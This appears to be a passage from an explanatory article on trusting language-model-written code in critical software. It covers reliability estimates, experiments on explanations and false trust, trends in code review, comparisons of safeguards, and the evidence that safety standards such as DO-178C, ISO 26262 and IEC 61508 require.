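Critical software is software whose failure can do serious harm, such as injuring people or causing an explosion at a chemical plant. The definition doesn't depend on how complicated the program is. Ten lines that decide when an insulin pump delivers a dose are critical, while a video game with a million lines usually isn't. Whether a function is critical also depends on the product that uses it. If the `write_configuration` function from the previous section crashes because a folder is missing, a desktop program shows an error message, but a ventilator might start with old settings.

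### How a record of correct answers can mislead

Before engineers use a model's work in critical software, they will probably check how often its earlier work was correct. If some of those correct results came from flawed reasoning, this record can make the model look more reliable than it is.

Here is an illustrative example, with two main figures that are assumptions and don't come from any study. A model has written many functions, and all of them passed their tests. The functions with sound reasoning behind them also work on new inputs 99% of the time, and those with flawed reasoning do so 60% of the time. If f is the flawed share, then:

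reliability = 0.99 × (1 − f) + 0.60 × f = 0.99 − 0.39f

| Flawed share | One function works on a new input | Twenty functions all work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 98.9% | 81% |
| 12% | 94.3% | 31% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 1% |

The strongest models had a flawed share of 0.2% on output prediction, and Mistral had 50%. The 12% is close to the flawed share Zhang and colleagues found among programs that passed their tests. At 12%, a team that expects one failure in 100 gets nearly six. The last column is for a system that needs twenty such functions to work in sequence.

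The result depends heavily on how often functions with flawed reasoning work on new inputs. If that rate were 95% instead of 60%, the 31% would become 74%. The true rate probably varies with the kind of flaw, since some flawed plans only misdescribe correct code.

The last column also assumes that the twenty functions fail independently. If the model instead has a 12% chance of misunderstanding the whole codebase and otherwise understands all of it, all twenty functions work about 72% of the time. If they always worked or failed together, the figure would be 94.3%, the same as for one function. A system with backups or checks between the steps could also survive some failures that this calculation counts as fatal.

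### Whether explanations help people notice wrong answers

A person who reads the model's explanation might be expected to catch the flawed cases. Experiments suggest that this often doesn't work.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some of the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

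| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. The table doesn't support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The other differences in the last column are also uncertain, because each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments. Presenting arguments for and against an answer looks promising, but the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

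Asking participants whether the trace had helped them gave a clearer result. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 45% of the answers in the first group were wrong, compared with 56% in the second. So participants' trust differed greatly with their impression of the trace, even though that impression was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct.

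Larger experiments support the same conclusion. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) found in a preregistered experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions may therefore help people catch errors like the triangle whose third side was 16 and then 13, but most flawed explanations don't contradict themselves so openly. In an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy, but the people who saw them were worse at detecting the model's errors.

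One possible reason, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes from earlier research, is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content. Warnings may not fix this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people saw a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but people generally didn't get better at telling when to rely on the model.

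None of these experiments tested people on code. A closer study is *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), which showed 173 programmers solutions to a programming problem, with or without comments written by a model, and measured how similar the programmers' own submissions were to those solutions. The comments influenced how much of the code people adopted, regardless of expertise. The experiment didn't test whether the comments led people to adopt wrong code.

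### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked about 14,300 people how far they trust the output of AI tools at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
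| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that include some trust and reports that trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. The figures aren't comparable, because the 2025 survey offered different answer choices. Someone who trusts only what they can check could reasonably have said in 2025 that they don't trust AI. The 2025 survey is comparable with the previous one, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that trust in the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33% between them.

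The most relevant figure for critical software is the 6.6% of respondents who trust AI with important decisions. Nearly half trust it only if they can easily verify its output, which is sensible as long as they do verify it.

### Review when there is more code than reviewers

At most companies, a developer submits a change as a "pull request" and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

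| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If the percentages start from a similar period, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

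He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They describe these measures as coarse. A function that fails only in an unusual case may go unnoticed for months, so the measures are least informative about the errors that flawed reasoning tends to cause.

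The decline wasn't specific to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports something similar for open-source AI research projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a few people who submit a lot of code.

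For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company about code review and surveyed 2,590. Each row below shows how developers compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding. Those not counted in a row saw no change.

| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
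| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

These are memories and impressions, and only 9% of the people invited took part. The second row still matters here because reviewers used to be able to ask the author why a line was there. One interviewee now gets the answer that the AI wrote it and the author left it that way. The model's own explanation may then be the only reasoning available to the reviewer.

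Among reviewers, 71% said they now concentrate more on design and intent, partly because AI tools catch small defects. Missing folders and unhandled negative numbers are small defects, so a person is now less likely to catch them if the AI tools miss them. Reviewers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, although 78% of them thought it improved the quality of their reviews.

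### The argument that verification makes reasoning irrelevant

One response is that a model's reasoning doesn't matter as long as someone verifies its output. Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, a Google system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nobody knows how it arrives at a prediction, but biologists find the predictions useful. Kambhampati told the magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides and checks the model. The same argument applies to programmers, who sometimes write working code for bad reasons. Their employers test the code without examining the reasoning behind it.

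The argument is right when the check is complete, meaning that it would catch any error that matters. The reasoning the model wrote then makes no difference. If a model says that 2639 is 7 × 13 × 29, multiplying the numbers shows whether it is right. If a function takes two inputs with 256 possible values each, a computer can compare its output with a trusted reference for all 65,536 combinations.

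For most software, tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Code can also run and still be wrong, although the article in Quanta Magazine calls programming a "verifiable" field because code either runs or doesn't. To judge the untested inputs, an engineer needs some argument that the code handles them too. A sound explanation can provide one even if it isn't faithful, because a correct argument about a program holds no matter who wrote it or whether the model used it. But somebody has to check the argument, since a flawed one can look just as convincing.

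A flawed explanation can also reveal an error that the tests missed. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a Java library whose code returns a piece of text without checking whether it exists. One repair tool wrongly explained that the mistake was returning this text at all, which is often the right thing to do. The tool's patch passed the tests but was incorrect. A developer who read the explanation closely would have had reason to check the patch again.

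Verification also requires a clear specification, and the specification is often unclear, as it was for most of the SWE-bench patches that Wang and colleagues examined by hand. More tests don't help if nobody knows which result they should require. The model's text is useful here because it may include the model's interpretation of the request. If the model writes that a path can end in only one slash, the engineer can ask the customer whether that is true. The engineer should then try a path with two slashes, because the code may not match the text.

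The argument fails completely when the result is the diagnosis itself. After an accident, investigators may ask a model why a controller shut down and use the answer to decide which other machines to stop. A patch that makes one controller work again doesn't confirm the diagnosis. Nguyen Tung and colleagues had people label 1,756 explanations from three repair tools, and 69.3% were wrong (57.1% with GPT-4o). The tools used older models, GPT-4o and CodeLlama 13B, so the 69.3% figure is weak evidence about current models. It also includes failed repairs, so it doesn't measure how often a correct repair comes with a wrong explanation.

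### What each safeguard establishes

| Safeguard | What it establishes if it succeeds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | The result for this input | Every other input |
| Independent tests | The program does what the tester expected in the chosen cases | Cases the tester didn't think of |
| Property-based tests | A general rule held on many generated inputs | Rare inputs, and faults that obey the rule |
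| Formal proof | The program meets its written specification on every input | The specification and the proof's assumptions |
| Human review | A person found no problem | Whatever the reviewer overlooked or didn't read |
| A second model that grades the reasoning | The text looked sound to that model | The code, and errors that both models make |

When a program can be run safely, running it is better than asking a model to predict its output. Giving the model a computed result to reason with is less dependable than running the program. Abdollahi and colleagues corrected only about 58% of a sample of errors that way.

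Tests are independent if their author worked from the requirements and not from the code. If the same model writes the code and the tests, one mistaken assumption can affect both. A model that wrote `write_configuration` without handling missing folders will probably not test for them either.

In a property-based test, the developer states a rule and a program generates inputs to try to break it, so the developer doesn't need to know the right output for each input. For the SymPy bug, the rule could be that the library accepts the same points whether evaluation is on or off. CodeStory's patch breaks this rule at (I, 1), so a test that generates imaginary coordinates would probably have caught it. However, a patch that accepted every point in both settings would pass.

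The number of generated inputs limits what such a test can show. If a program passes on 3,000 random inputs, it probably fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of that kind. This is strong evidence that a photo editor is reliable, but weak evidence for a brake controller that makes a hundred decisions a second.

A formal proof covers every input. In a system such as Lean, a program checks each step of the proof, so a model can't reach the conclusion by an invalid step, however confused its chain of thought was. The main remaining risk is that the specification leaves something out. If it doesn't mention missing folders, a developer could prove that `write_configuration` is correct for folders that exist and miss the bug. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what the user needs.

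Of the safeguards in the table, only human review lets someone question the requirement itself, but it depends on reviewers' time and attention. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require human review of every change. StrongDM, a software company, instead instructs its agents that people must not review the code. The developers in the survey rated review most helpful when organisations gave it proper time and when authors checked their own changes before submitting them, but nobody measured whether these practices reduced defects.

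Reviewers who read a chain of thought also have to remember that it may not show how the model got its answer. Sherwood (2026) asked about this on a mailing list, in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, and another safety engineer recalled a chain that stated "1+1=1" and then continued as if the result were 2.

Using a second model as a grader takes few resources, but its value depends on how often the explanations are wrong. Nguyen Tung and colleagues built a detector that checks whether a repair model's explanations are consistent. It rewrites the faulty program in some ways that keep the bug and in others that change it. The repair model explains how to fix each version, then classifies each explanation as applying to the original program or not. An explanation should apply if and only if its version keeps the original bug. If the model contradicts itself too often, the detector flags its explanation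 for the original program as wrong.

With GPT-4o, the detector caught 50% of the wrong explanations and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct ones. Suppose that a better model gets 100 of 1,000 explanations wrong, and that the detector works equally well on it. The detector would flag 131 explanations, only 50 of them wrong, and pass the other 50 wrong ones. About 6% of the explanations it passes would be wrong, compared with 10% without the detector. That is still far too many for a system in which one wrong diagnosis can injure someone.

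In this study, overall performance fell for all three repair tools when a stronger grader, Claude Opus 4.5, judged which explanations applied to the original program. But weaker models had written those explanations about altered programs, so the result doesn't show how well Claude would do if someone gave it the original code and asked whether an explanation was right.

Combining safeguards helps most when they miss different faults. If tests miss 10% of faults, a reviewer misses 30%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 3%. But if the reviewer only checks the test results, the two together could still miss 10%.

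### What safety standards accept as evidence

In many industries, a standard governs how engineers develop critical software. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ladkin, 2025) lists DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and IEC 61508 for industrial plants and many other systems. All three require more evidence when a failure would do more harm. DO-178C, for instance, has five levels, from E for software with no effect on safety to A for software whose failure could cause a crash.

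As well as test results, the standards require engineers to document how they developed the software and why they believe it is correct, partly because tests can't demonstrate the required reliability. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years.

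Under DO-178C, they write down the requirements, link each one to the code that implements it, and derive tests from the requirements. They then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In `write_configuration`, the decision to stop depends on two conditions:

| File exists | Overwriting allowed | Function stops |
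|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

The first two tests differ only in whether overwriting is allowed, and the first and third differ only in whether the file exists, so these three tests are enough. They also run every line of the function. But if the folder exists in all three, they pass despite the bug, because no coverage measure can reveal missing code. A test based on the requirement to create missing folders would find the bug, as long as someone wrote that requirement down.

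A formal proof can replace some of the testing under a supplement to DO-178C. IEC 61508 ranks evidence by its rigour, and the highest rank requires systematic reasoning that the software has the property in question. Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software* explains that the lowest rank is enough for the two lowest safety levels, while the third level calls for the middle rank where a suitable technique exists. Reasoning can therefore count as evidence under these standards, but only if other engineers can check it. A model's account of its own work doesn't count until somebody has checked it.

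The current editions of all three standards are older than the language models that write code, but their rules for software tools can apply to a model. Under ISO 26262, engineers assess whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch it. They need little confidence in a model that writes code if other methods thoroughly check everything it produces, but much more in a model that acts as the final reviewer, because no later step would catch its mistakes.

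Recent proposals mostly follow this approach. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes using AI for the design, code, tests and reviews of automotive software, classifying each AI tool under ISO 26262, and checking the results with conventional methods such as static analysis, which examines code without running it. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), from Nvidia, describes AI reviewers that decide whether AI-generated work may proceed and are themselves classified as tools. It calls these reviewers deterministic, and a deterministic reviewer always gives the same verdict for the same input, which makes it easier to test but also means it repeats its mistakes.

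Others are more cautious. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems with language models, warns that the models' output may not be good enough for these systems. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* argues that models write code faster than teams can produce the evidence to justify it. The company sells software for managing such evidence, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the review figures above point to the same problem. These proposals and opinions come from individual engineers and companies, and none has the force of a standard. A new edition of IEC 61508 is due in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Analog Devices.
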